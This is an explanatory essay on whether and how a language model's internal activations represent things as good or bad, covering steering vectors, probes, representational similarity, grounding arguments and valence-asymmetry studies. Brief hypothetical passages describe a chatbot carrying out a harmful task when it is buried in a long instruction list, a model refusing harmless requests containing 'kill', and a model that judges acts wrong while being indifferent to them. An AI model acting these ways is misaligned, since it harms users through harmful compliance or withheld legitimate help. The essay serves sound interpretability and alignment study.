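# What it means for a neural network to represent something as good or bad

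## The question, and how a network represents a concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it runs, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Some researchers look among them for a representation of value. They study whether the network marks an action or an outcome as good or bad, and whether that mark affects what the network then produces. This matters to people who worry about dangerous AI, because a model's statement that killing is terrible reveals little by itself about the computation behind it.

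A commenter on an internet forum, whose comment survives as quotations in a reply by an account called valueshift research, thought that nobody can define "good" for a machine except by pointing. On this view, some region of the machine's internal space is where it handles sunshine and lollypops, and "we only know that because the 'good' stuff is there". The question is then whether thoughts of "kill all humans" are more like the sunshine and lollypops or more like fear and death.

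The same commenter saw that this could fail if a model's arrangement of concepts did not contain human valence (how positive or negative a thing is). If death appeared between sunshine and lollypops, for example, the system might have no concept of value. The person who replied proposed choosing several well-defined concepts as reference points and mapping vaguer ones between them. If lollypops and death turned out to be neighbours, researchers would at least know it and could start thinking about what to do.

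The measurement takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the result is harder to interpret. Philosophers still disagree about whether a concept can get its whole meaning from its relations to other concepts, and only experiments can settle whether any actual model's arrangement of concepts is alien.

### From a phrase to a point in space

A language model given the phrase "kill all humans" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each word here as one token. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads the current list for a token, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier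 tokens, so the list at "humans" can come to include information about "kill". MLP sublayers, which are small networks inside each layer, work on one token at a time. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in language models, probes the residual stream because the stream combines the contributions of both components in one representation.

The list of numbers at one token after one layer is called an activation vector. It can be thought of as a point in space, with each number giving the position along one dimension. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token.

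Individual units in a network sometimes match a recognisable concept, but many match nothing that anyone can name, as Bau (2024) explains in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart developed an alternative view in the 1980s, in which every unit helps encode many concepts and each concept corresponds to a pattern across all the units. This is why interpretability researchers talk about directions. A direction is a line through the space of the units' values along which some property of the text varies, so moving one way might mean "more French" or "more angry". A good–bad axis, if a model has one, would be a direction of this kind.

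### Finding a direction, and finding a place on it

Shrink the 10,000 numbers to two, and suppose that at some layer four reference concepts have these made-up activation vectors: sunshine (4, 5), lollypops (6, 3), fear (0, 2), death (2, 0). The two good ones average (5, 4) and the two bad ones (1, 1). Subtract the bad average from the good and the answer is (4, 3), an arrow that points from the bad examples towards the good ones. This is a difference-of-means vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the general formula:

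$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

Here *h* is an activation vector and the bar means an average. The first term averages over the texts that exhibit the concept, and the second over the texts that lack it or oppose it. The choice of second set matters because good minus neutral can give a different vector from good minus bad.

Most texts contain many tokens, so researchers also have to choose which tokens' activations to use. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had a model write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over all the stories for that emotion. From this they subtracted the mean across all the emotions they studied. Their vector for "afraid" therefore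 represents how fear differs from the average emotion, which is slightly different from how it differs from calm.

Now suppose that "kill all humans" lands at (2, 1). To place it on the axis, draw a line in the direction (4, 3) through the average of all the examples, which is (3, 2.5), and drop a perpendicular from the point to the line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sets up the projection in this way. With **a** for the activation vector and **μ** for the overall average, the position is

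$$p = \frac{(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

and it comes to −1.7, on a scale where the good average sits at +2.5 and the bad average at −2.5. In this toy model, then, the thought of killing everyone lies about two thirds of the way from the middle to the bad end.

Many papers instead report cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. It is easy to misuse because the result depends on the point from which the vectors are measured. The cosine between (2, 1) and (4, 3) is 0.98, which would make killing everyone look almost perfectly good. If we first subtract the overall average from (2, 1), the cosine becomes −0.94, although the model hasn't changed. The first value is so high because all four reference concepts happen to lie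 off to one side of zero, so they all point in roughly the same direction when measured from zero. Anyone who reports that a thought is "near" the bad concepts therefore has to say where they measured from.

Small cosines also need careful interpretation. Bau's notes describe how a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, provided most of the concepts are absent most of the time. Their directions then overlap, so two unrelated concepts may have a small positive cosine only because there are too few dimensions to keep them all orthogonal.

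### Reading a property and changing it

A probe is another way to get a direction. The researcher labels a set of examples as good or bad and trains a simple classifier to tell their activation vectors apart. A linear probe gives each vector **x** a score, **w**·**x** + *b*, and the learned weights **w** serve as the direction. When the target is a quantity, such as how strongly people approve of something, the researcher fits a regression instead. The difference-of-means vector joins the centres of the two groups of vectors, while a probe's weights are fitted to separate the groups as well as possible. The two directions can differ noticeably if the examples also vary a lot in some irrelevant respect, such as length or formality.

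A successful probe shows that the information is there. It doesn't show that the network does anything with it, and with thousands of numbers to draw on, a classifier can latch on to all sorts of correlations. So researchers intervene. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Adding half of (4, 3) to the toy vector for "kill all humans" moves it from −1.7 to +0.8, which is on the good side. If the model then starts writing approvingly of the idea, the direction plays some part in producing the text. If nothing changes, the probe may have picked up something the network doesn't use, or the added vector may have been too small or added at the wrong layer.

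*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) builds these ideas into a test for when a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern has to carry information about the property, and the model has to use that information, so that removing it hurts performance. It must also be possible for the pattern to misrepresent. Suppose a comedian's friend writes "you killed it tonight" and the activations shift along a direction thought to represent death. We can call this a mistake only if we already hold that the direction represents death and doesn't simply detect the letters k-i-l-l. Chalmers accepts the roles of information and use, but he sees the possibility of error more as a condition that any decent theory of representation should meet than as something that fixes what a state represents.

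### Whose evaluation it is

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust that model on dialogues to make its replies helpful, accurate and less often harmful. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the network to an author. They give a base model the opening of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. In the model's continuation, David has been pursuing the same job for months and writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story this way, the network has to model what David wants. Marks and colleagues call such characters personas. In their view, the Assistant that users talk to is another persona, which post-training refines. They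 are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this account explains.

Even as a partial account, it makes the phrase "the model thinks killing is bad" ambiguous, because "the model" could mean the network, the Assistant, or a villain set up by a user's prompt. If the network's activations represent Linda's failure as good while it is writing the character David, that evaluation belongs to David.

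### Four things the claim can mean

Suppose someone measures a real model and reports that its thought of killing everyone is near its negative concepts. Calling it a "thought" goes beyond the evidence. Chalmers points out that when the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, a system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew which proposition it was representing, we would still need to know whether the system holds it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Leaving those complications aside, the report could still mean four different things.

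Representing something as bad might mean only *association*, in the sense that the activation vector lies towards fear and death and away from sunshine. The forum commenter's comparison would measure this, but a network could have such associations without any notion of wrongdoing. "The earthquake killed thousands" should fall in the same region, although earthquakes do nobody wrong. Chemotherapy is also associated with pain and dread, although oncologists are right to prescribe it.

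Or it might mean *judgement*, that the network represents the act as wrong. This requires distinguishing a murder from an earthquake, which is harmful but not wrong. But a network can judge an act to be wrong without any dislike of it. A novelist writing a villain who enjoys murder because it is wrong has to keep that wrongness in mind. Similarly, a language model playing a villain could represent an act as wrong and have the character choose it for that reason. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, makes the related point that an AI having a concept of goodness does not show that the concept drives its behavior.

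Philosophers call the human version of this figure the amoralist, someone apparently rational who makes moral judgements and is completely indifferent to them. They disagree about whether such a person is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the dominant view, named after David Hume, is that belief never motivates without a desire, which allows for amoralists. Others hold that a moral belief can motivate by itself. Noncognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs, and think a sincere moral judgement expresses an inclination for or against something that the speaker already has. A noncognitivist would say that a network which represents killing as wrong, but has no tendency against it, is only sorting acts by what people call wrong. That may be the right way to use the word "judgement", but anyone worried about the network would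 still have to check whether it has a tendency against killing.

Researchers who want to know whether a network represents something as good or bad would be looking for *preference*. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive representations, such as representing an ice cream as cold, from evaluative ones, such as representing it as good. An evaluative representation, in the paper's sense, represents how favourable the thing is to the model in its current context. A representation of "wrong" may not be evaluative. For some systems or personas, it could be another description, like "cold".

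A system can have a real preference and still act against it. Suppose a chatbot always picks a harmless task over a harmful one when offered both, but complies when given the harmful task alone at the end of a long list of instructions. This looks like what philosophers call weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement. Plato's Socrates denied that this ever happens, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes a passage in which he insists that nobody continues with one course of action while believing a better one is open to them. A follower of Socrates would say that the chatbot's preference changed when the situation did. That reply is somewhat plausible under Gilg and colleagues' definition, which ties preference to the current context. To show that a model acted against its preference, one would have to measure the preference in the same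 situation in which it acted.

*Conduct* is whether the model does the thing. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of model abilities, similarly separates moral judgement, which it treats as matching a situation to the right moral label, from moral motivation and from carrying out a decision despite fear or opposition. But it assesses motivation by whether a model's outputs stay consistent with the model's stated principles under pressure. A model that calls an act wrong and does it anyway would therefore fail on motivation, whether it had no preference against the act or had one that it didn't act on under pressure.

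Good conduct doesn't imply any of the rest, either. A model that refuses every request containing the word "kill" will refuse to help a user kill a crowd of people, but it will also refuse to help a programmer kill a frozen process. It may well answer a user who asks for help with the massacre in other words.

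## Can meaning consist only of relations between concepts?

The forum commenter proposed judging a network's thought of killing everyone by what lies near it, which requires reference points such as lollypops and death. A reference point helps only if someone already knows what it stands for, but inside the network "death" is another list of numbers. We could explain that list by its neighbours, perhaps "funeral" and "grief", and explain those by their own neighbours. Either the explanation must eventually reach something outside the network, or the pattern of neighbours is all the meaning there is. Linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have defended the second answer, or something close to it, for about a century.

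### Words, roles and positions

In *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure described a language as a system of differences. English has "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, while French uses "mouton" for both. For Saussure, "sheep" and "mouton" therefore differ in value even when they refer to the same animal, because only "sheep" contrasts with a separate word for the meat. Arseniev-Koehler (2021) points out in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* that, on this account, if people used a misspelling exactly as they use the correct spelling, the two would mean the same. Structuralists who built on Saussure, such as the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, looked for pairs of concepts, like good and evil, that get their meaning from their opposition to each other. On this view, nobody could have the concept of good without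 the concept of evil.

The American philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed a related view, conceptual role semantics, in the 1970s and 1980s. On this view, a concept's meaning is the part it plays in a thinker's inferences, perceptions and decisions. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) borrow an example from Block in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. Most people who learn the equation *f* = *ma* can't say what force or mass ultimately is. They learn how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another, and this seems to be enough for them to think about force.

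Harman and Block both thought that meaning involves more than links between concepts, but they defined a concept's role differently. Harman included links to the world, so part of the role of "red" is that red things prompt people to think it. Block kept the role inside the head and added reference (what a concept picks out in the world) as a second ingredient of meaning.

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied the idea to neural networks, and Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, traces how his proposal changed. In Churchland's 1989 version, each unit in a layer measures some feature, so the layer's activity is a point whose coordinates give the amount of each feature. By 1998 he had dropped the fixed features and held that a point gets its content from its distances to other points, especially to prototypes. A prototype is the average of all the points in a category.

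One of Churchland's examples was a network that the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell helped build, which recognised photographs of eleven people. Its activation space split into faces and non-faces, and the faces split into male and female. A point halfway between the male and female prototypes represented a face of ambiguous gender. If Churchland was right, being close to the prototype of bad things and far from the prototype of good ones is all that makes a concept the concept of something bad.

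### Can two networks share a concept?

In a 1992 passage quoted in Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to Churchland's claim that two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. Two people presumably have the same space when its dimensions stand for the same properties for both of them. But whether Ann's first dimension stands for the same property as Ben's is a question about sameness of meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain. Two networks may not even have the same number of dimensions.

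Relying on relations instead of dimensions leads to another difficulty, called holism. If a concept gets its meaning from its relations to all the others, then changing one concept changes the meaning of all of them. Suppose Ann thinks executions are wrong and Ben doesn't. We would normally say they disagree about executions. But if the link to "execution" helps to fix what "wrong" means, then Ann and Ben mean different things by "wrong", and each may be right in their own sense of the word. Likewise, training a model a little longer would replace all its concepts.

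If only some links between concepts fix meaning, a theory of meaning has to separate those links from the rest. For example, it might count "bachelors are unmarried" as part of what "bachelor" means, and "bachelors are untidy" as only an opinion about bachelors. Fodor and Lepore think there is no principled way to draw this line, and many philosophers since W. V. Quine have thought the same.

A more popular answer is that people don't need identical concepts, only sufficiently similar ones. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity isn't enough. Lying comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true of a comatose Nixon. Two things can also each resemble a third without resembling each other. "Cat" resembles part of the meaning of a sentence about a leopard, since both animals are felines, and the leopard sentence resembles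 one about an explosion, since both concern something dangerous, but cats and explosions have very little in common. Similarity also does a poor job of explaining what people do. A woman who wants a diamond and knows where to buy a zircon has no reason to go to the shop, even though the two stones are similar.

These examples show that two things are always similar in some respect, and that a similarity score alone doesn't specify which. Similarity is still useful when the respect is specified, as when a jeweller compares stones by hardness. The omission matters when interpreting a model from the geometry of its representations. A measure that puts "kill humans" close to "don't kill humans" might correctly capture their shared subject matter but miss that they call for opposite actions.

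### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that relations fix meaning. What they denied was that nobody could compare the relations in two different networks. Their method ignores the dimensions. They give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and then ask whether the two lists of distances rise and fall together:

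$$d_{ij}=\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert,\qquad \text{similarity}=\operatorname{corr}\left(d^{X},d^{Y}\right)$$

With *m* inputs, each list contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. The result is 1 if the lists match perfectly up to scale and around 0 if they are unrelated.

In the toy network of the previous section, sunshine was at (4, 5), lollypops at (6, 3), fear at (0, 2) and death at (2, 0). Imagine a second network that puts sunshine at (−10, 8), lollypops at (−6, 12), fear at (−4, 0) and death at (0, 4). This is the first arrangement rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, so no coordinate means the same thing in both networks. But every distance between concepts is exactly twice as large in the second network. For example, sunshine and lollypops are 2.8 apart in the first and 5.7 apart in the second, and sunshine and fear are 5 and 10 apart. The correlation between the two sets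 of distances is therefore exactly 1.

To try this on real networks, Laakso and Cottrell trained some with only three hidden units (the units between input and output) to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The samples were readings of light at different wavelengths. The networks received them in four formats, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the senses of different species. The first format used twelve decimal numbers, and the second used 96 binary digits. The third spread each reading over five units, and the fourth gave only the sample's serial number in a list sorted by colour. Five networks learned from each format, starting from different random weights.

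The distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same format, above 0.8 across the first three formats, and somewhat less with the serial numbers. Some of this agreement existed before training, because the decimal and spread-out inputs were already almost perfectly correlated. But Townsend reports that in the fuller study the pair published in 2000, the inputs correlated only about 0.2 with the hidden layers, so the networks had rearranged the colours and not just copied them. That study also varied the size of the hidden layer, and networks with three or more hidden units correlated with each other at about 0.9.

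Townsend repeated those experiments with similar results and then tried the method on faces. He trained networks to name the person in a photograph, using one set of ten people with eight photographs each and another of fifteen people with eleven each. He compared the distances between all the photographs, and also the distances between prototypes, one for each person. The second comparison is a more direct test of Churchland's claim that the arrangement of the categories carries their content.

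| Average correlation between networks | Ten people | Fifteen people |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hidden units, all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 80 hidden units, prototypes only | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 hidden units, all photographs | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 25 hidden units, prototypes only | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks named the faces accurately, and the original method gave them high similarity scores, but they arranged the people relative to one another in almost entirely different ways. The scores were high because every network put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart, which alone makes the lists of distances correlate. The larger networks' arrangements did match one another, but Townsend couldn't tell whether the people placed close together would look alike to a human. His colour networks' arrangements, by contrast, matched both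 one another and human judgements of which colours are similar.

It's unclear whether value is more like colour or more like faces. Light and the eye give colours a definite order, but a network that only has to name people has no need to place Ann nearer to Beth than to Carl. By the same reasoning, a network that only had to separate good from bad would have no need to place murder nearer to theft than to earthquakes. Two such networks could get a high similarity score and still disagree about everything within the bad half. (Language models learn far more than that one distinction, so whether they agree is a separate, empirical question.)

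More important for the philosophy, the method also requires somebody to know which points are red and which are blue, because it compares the distance between red and blue in one network with the distance between them in the other. Laakso and Cottrell state this assumption openly and label each point by the stimulus that produced it. Their method answers the charge that nobody can compare two networks, but it relies on the coloured samples, which are outside both networks.

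The pattern alone can sometimes tell us which point is which. In a 2012 experiment that Townsend describes, Rajeev Raizada and Andrew Connolly used brain scans of people looking at things from eight categories. They took one person's eight activity patterns without labels, tried all 40,320 ways of labelling them, and kept the labelling under which the similarities between patterns best matched the average of the other people's. Across six people, the method got 44 of the 48 labels right. This is impressive evidence that relations carry information about content. But the researchers knew in advance what the eight categories were, and they had labelled scans from everyone else.

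### Newman's objection

If we don't have a list of candidates and know only that a network's concepts mirror the structure of something, that tells us little. The mathematician Max Newman showed this in 1928 when he criticized Bertrand Russell's view that we can know the structure of the external world but not the nature of the things in it.

Take the four reference concepts and one relation between them, "is the nearest neighbour of". In the toy network this relation links sunshine with lollypops and fear with death:

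$$R=\big\{\{\text{sunshine},\text{lollypops}\},\ \{\text{fear},\text{death}\}\big\}$$

Now take any four other things, such as a teaspoon, Norway, the number seven and last Tuesday. Let *f* match them with the concepts in that order, so that sunshine goes with the teaspoon, lollypops with Norway, fear with seven and death with Tuesday. Then define a new relation by copying the old one across:

$$R'=\big\{\{f(x),f(y)\} : \{x,y\}\in R\big\}$$

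*R′* links the teaspoon with Norway and the number seven with last Tuesday. It has the same structure as *R* because we built it that way, and we didn't need to know anything about Norway to do so. We can do this for any number of concepts, provided there are at least as many things to match them with. We can also do it for distances, by declaring that the teaspoon is 2.8 from Norway and assigning distances to the other five pairs in the same way. So if we know only that the four concepts mirror *some* relation among things in the world, all we know about the world is that it contains at least four things.

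Nothing actually connects a teaspoon with Norway, so we could require the relation in the world to be a real one, such as similarity in colour or causation. The claim would then no longer be trivial, since a network's distances may well fail to match the real similarities between colours. But naming the relation adds something that wasn't in the structure.

Even after we name the relation, the pattern may fit in more than one way. Suppose we ask people how alike sunshine, lollypops, fear and death are, and their answers match the toy network's six distances exactly. There are 24 ways to assign the four points to the four things, and two of them preserve every distance. One is the intended assignment, and the other swaps sunshine with death and lollypops with fear. Churchland expected that two structures would generally match in only one way, and they do if they are irregular enough, as the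 brain scans suggest. But when the arrangement of bad things mirrors that of good things, swapping the two preserves every distance, so the distances alone can't determine which side is good.

### What ties a language model's words to the world

The same dispute has come up again over language models because, until recently, many of them learned only from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text has no access to meaning. They imagined two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph, and an intelligent octopus that taps the cable. After listening for long enough, the octopus can send plausible replies. But it couldn't pick out a coconut if asked, because it has only encountered the word "coconut" alongside other words.

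Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People can think about perpetual motion machines, which can't exist, and about justice, which nobody can point to. They can also imagine a postage stamp the size of a house, or one made of scent by intelligent ants. They can recognise these as stamps without having seen examples, because they know that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, reference is one optional part of a concept's role. The octopus lacks some parts of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, much as people in 1700 lacked the part of the role of "water" that involves hydrogen.

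Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a model could learn the roles of concepts from text. Human concepts produced the text, so a model could infer their roles from it, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They cite evidence that the geometry of colour words in text-trained models resembles the geometry of colours, and that word vectors capture scales such as safe to dangerous.

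The examples are good, but they don't establish enough to support Piantadosi and Hill's conclusion. The postage stamp example shows that a concept isn't a list of the things it applies to. The concept of a postage stamp gets its meaning from "pay", "letter" and "deliver", and people who use those words have paid for things and received letters. The example doesn't show that a whole system of concepts could have meaning if none of them had ever been connected to anything outside the system.

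*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that relations between representations aren't enough to connect them to the world. It builds on an older thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, about trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. A language model has vectors instead of entries, but explaining one vector by its relations to others leads only to more vectors. Any number of webs of representations could be internally consistent, so something else has to select the one that fits our world. Logical words may be an exception. The way "and" combines with other expressions in inference is plausibly all there is to its meaning, and there's no object for it to refer to. It isn't obvious whether "bad" is like "and" in this respect, or like "coconut", which refers to things in the world.

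Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think cameras alone solve the problem. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. This network would link the word "dog" to images of dogs and the sound of barking. But these links would still run from one internal vector to another, and we would still need to explain what makes any of those vectors about dogs.

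Coelho Mollo and Millière's own solution has two parts, and both are available to a model that has only seen text. The first is a causal chain between a word and what it refers to. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned the word from others, who learned it from others, back to someone who handled it. A model trained on human writing is another link in the chain. The second part is a training history that gives the model a standard it can fail to meet. In pre-training, a false continuation counts as a success if most people would write it. In post-training, human raters compare the model's answers, partly on whether they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure to describe the world correctly and not just a failure to produce the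 right text.

The causal chain is plausible, and it explains how a word like "uranium" in a model's output can be about uranium even if no one interprets it that way. The argument from human feedback is weaker. Raters reward answers they believe are true, so if they all share a mistake, training will reinforce it. A defender can reply that truth is still the goal of training, even if training sometimes misses it. This is easier to defend for the capital of France than for what is harmful, because the raters' opinion may be the only standard of harm used in training.

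### Whether the model uses the correspondence

A model's vectors may mirror something real without representing it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that such correspondences are easy to find, for the reason Newman gave, and that they count as representation only if the system exploits them.

One question is whether the rest of the processing responds to the internal relations. If neurons happened to vary slightly in colour, their hues might match the layout of a city under some mapping, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue. The other question is whether the match with the world helps explain why the system succeeds. The distances between patterns in a frog's brain might, by luck, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain relied on the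 distances between its patterns, the asteroids would not help explain why it succeeds in catching flies.

There is reasonable evidence on the first question. In an experiment that Williams describes, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answers "What is the capital of Poland?" partly by adding a particular vector, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was about to produce "China", it could produce "Beijing" instead, though the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

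The second question is harder, because text has a structure of its own. A model's vectors for countries and capitals might match political geography, or they might match the statistics of which words occur together. These usually agree, so Williams suggests looking for cases where they differ. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could shift the arrangement of the model's vectors slightly towards the real capitals or towards the word statistics, and see which change improves its answers more. For a base model, improvement means predicting likelier text, while for a model trained on human ratings it can mean giving truer answers.

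None of the studies Williams surveys ran this comparison in full. The closest was a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues on two small pre-trained models. They moved the activations for a city away from its correct latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming its country. But they didn't test the rival explanation based on word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, whereas Williams thinks a base model succeeds when it predicts text correctly.

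*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the game Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The probes might have computed the board from a record of the moves, so researchers also edited the activations, and the model then chose moves that suited the edited board. So the model uses an internal structure that matches the board. But written descriptions of harm don't determine how harmful something is in the way that a list of moves completely determines the board.

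Williams's test applies fairly directly to value. People write about sharks with far more dread than they write about stairs, though stairs kill many more people. If a model's vectors place sharks much nearer to the bad end, the vectors may reflect the tone of what people write rather than the harm. The model could correctly place "kill all humans" at the bad end for the same reason, but it might place an equally harmful plan elsewhere if the plan were written like a logistics report.

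Agreement between models can't settle whether meaning consists only of relations between concepts. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) criticise the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", a 2024 proposal that large models are coming to organise information in similar ways because they are all approximating one underlying reality. Their criticism relies on a problem raised by Fodor. If an internal state occurs both when a system sees a dog and when it sees a horse in bad light, the state might mean "dog" or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse". Even perfect agreement between two systems with this state wouldn't show which meaning is correct. So similar structure may show only that similar structures are useful to models trained on large datasets.

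To avoid this problem, Landau and Keren turn to theories that tie content to function, on which a state represents whatever it is supposed to help the system respond to. A state usually gets this kind of function from its history, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment illustrates a problem with relying on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a perfect copy of a living person. The copy walks and talks like the original, but because it has no history, its thoughts are about nothing on a strict version of the theory. The philosopher Nicholas Shea relaxes the theory by letting a new system acquire content as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from the results.

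A network whose weights came together by chance would be the same kind of case. If its weights matched a trained model's, it would produce the same text and carry out the same plans, and anyone those plans threatened would have the same reasons to worry. For safety, then, what a representation does now matters more than how it arose. Its history can still matter for deciding whether the network has made a mistake.

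### Three claims about relations

Someone who says that the meaning of "bad" lies in its relations to other concepts could be making any of three claims.

The boldest claim is that meaning consists only of relations between concepts. Newman's argument defeats this for ordinary concepts, since the same pattern of relations fits any sufficiently large collection of things. The claim may hold for "and" and "or". To defend it for "bad", someone would have to argue that "bad" is really a logical word, or that there is nothing for it to be about.

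A more modest claim is that meaning consists of relations between concepts together with something outside the web of concepts, such as perception, action, a causal chain through other speakers, or a history of success and failure. Newman's objection doesn't refute this claim. Harman and Block each held a version of it, and Piantadosi and Hill are closer to it than their title suggests, because they allow reference and perception to be part of a concept's role. But it still leaves Fodor and Lepore's question of which relations count. The best available answer is probably that concepts are shared to a degree and in particular respects, which we should state. Ann and Ben can then share enough of the concept "wrong" to disagree about executions, because they both treat what they call wrong as something to avoid and to blame people for.

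The least demanding claim is that relations between concepts are evidence of meaning. Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of the hypothesis behind word embeddings, the learned word vectors that preceded today's language models. On the strong reading, a word's meaning is its pattern of use. On the weak reading, the two are correlated. Everyone in this debate, including Fodor, could accept the weak reading, because evidence of meaning need not be what meaning consists of.

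The forum commenter's comparison needs only this last claim, but a thermometer has to be calibrated against something. Here, the axis is calibrated against the reference concepts, because people decided that sunshine is good and death is bad without using the network. Researchers can use those labels to interpret the axis, but the labels don't show that the network itself connects the vectors at one end with anything being bad.

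## What settles which end of the axis is good

In the toy network of sunshine, lollypops, fear and death, swapping good and bad would leave every distance unchanged because the network is symmetrical. A real network may not be, so its arrangement might show which side is good without any labels from people. A simpler map makes it easier to see how far an asymmetry would help.

### Mirror images

If the first number is how pleasant a feeling is and the second is how agitated it is, delight might be at (2, 1), calm at (2, −1), terror at (−2, 1) and gloom at (−2, −1). Delight and calm are then 2 apart, as are terror and gloom. Delight is 4 from terror, and calm is 4 from gloom. The two diagonals, delight to gloom and calm to terror, are both about 4.5.

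Now reverse the sign of every first number. Delight changes places with terror, and calm with gloom. The squared distance between any two concepts is

$$d^2=(x_1-x_2)^2+(y_1-y_2)^2$$

and reversing both *x*'s only changes the sign inside the first bracket, which the squaring removes. All six distances stay the same. Someone who had only the distances could draw either map, and nothing in them would favour putting delight on the right.

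If we add a fifth concept, despair, at (−3, 0), it is about 1.4 from terror and gloom and 5.1 from delight and calm, and no pleasant concept has a matching set of distances. The two sides are no longer interchangeable, because one has three concepts and the other has two. But the distances show only that one side is more crowded. To conclude that the crowded side is the bad one, we would need to know something else, such as that people distinguish more kinds of misery than of pleasure. A second network, trained on wedding speeches, might have three kinds of joy and two of sorrow with the same distances between them, and matching the two networks by shape would then pair its greatest joy with the first network's despair.

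Real networks do seem to be lopsided. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested three small chat models on sets of three sentences. In one set, the speaker has just got into a PhD programme, been rejected from it, or received an email about it. Venkatesh saved a model's activations on the good or bad news, then ran the model on the neutral sentence with one layer's activations replaced by the saved ones. This technique, activation patching, shows which layers carry information that affects the output. Venkatesh measured how far the model's next word shifted towards words like "congratulations" and away from words like "noted" and "sorry". Bad news had its largest effect 14–27% of the way through the layers, and good news 53–66%.

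Venkatesh mentions a loose parallel with animals, which process threats faster than rewards, but also offers the simpler explanation that words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive enough for early layers to pick up, while good news may take more context to recognise. Most of the measure's "negative" words, such as "okay", "fine" and "ordinary", are flat rather than bad, so it partly compares warm replies with indifferent ones. Venkatesh repeated the scoring with other lists, including words like "unfortunately" and "failed", and the sentences came out in a broadly similar order (correlations of 0.47 to 0.87), but this check did not cover the layer depths.

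If the difference in depth holds up in larger models, researchers could guess which end of an unlabelled axis is bad by looking for the one that matters in earlier layers. This method would have the same limitation as counting the concepts on each side, because it relies on examples already labelled good or bad. Venkatesh had to sort the sentences into good and bad news before finding that bad news peaks early.

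Venkatesh also concludes that positive and negative valence aren't two ends of a single axis. The steering results are mixed evidence for this. Adding the good-news direction made replies to neutral sentences more positive in 92–100% of cases, and subtracting it made them more negative in 70–84%, as we would expect if valence were a single axis. The bad-news direction fit that expectation less well, and in the smallest model it pushed replies the opposite way from its label.

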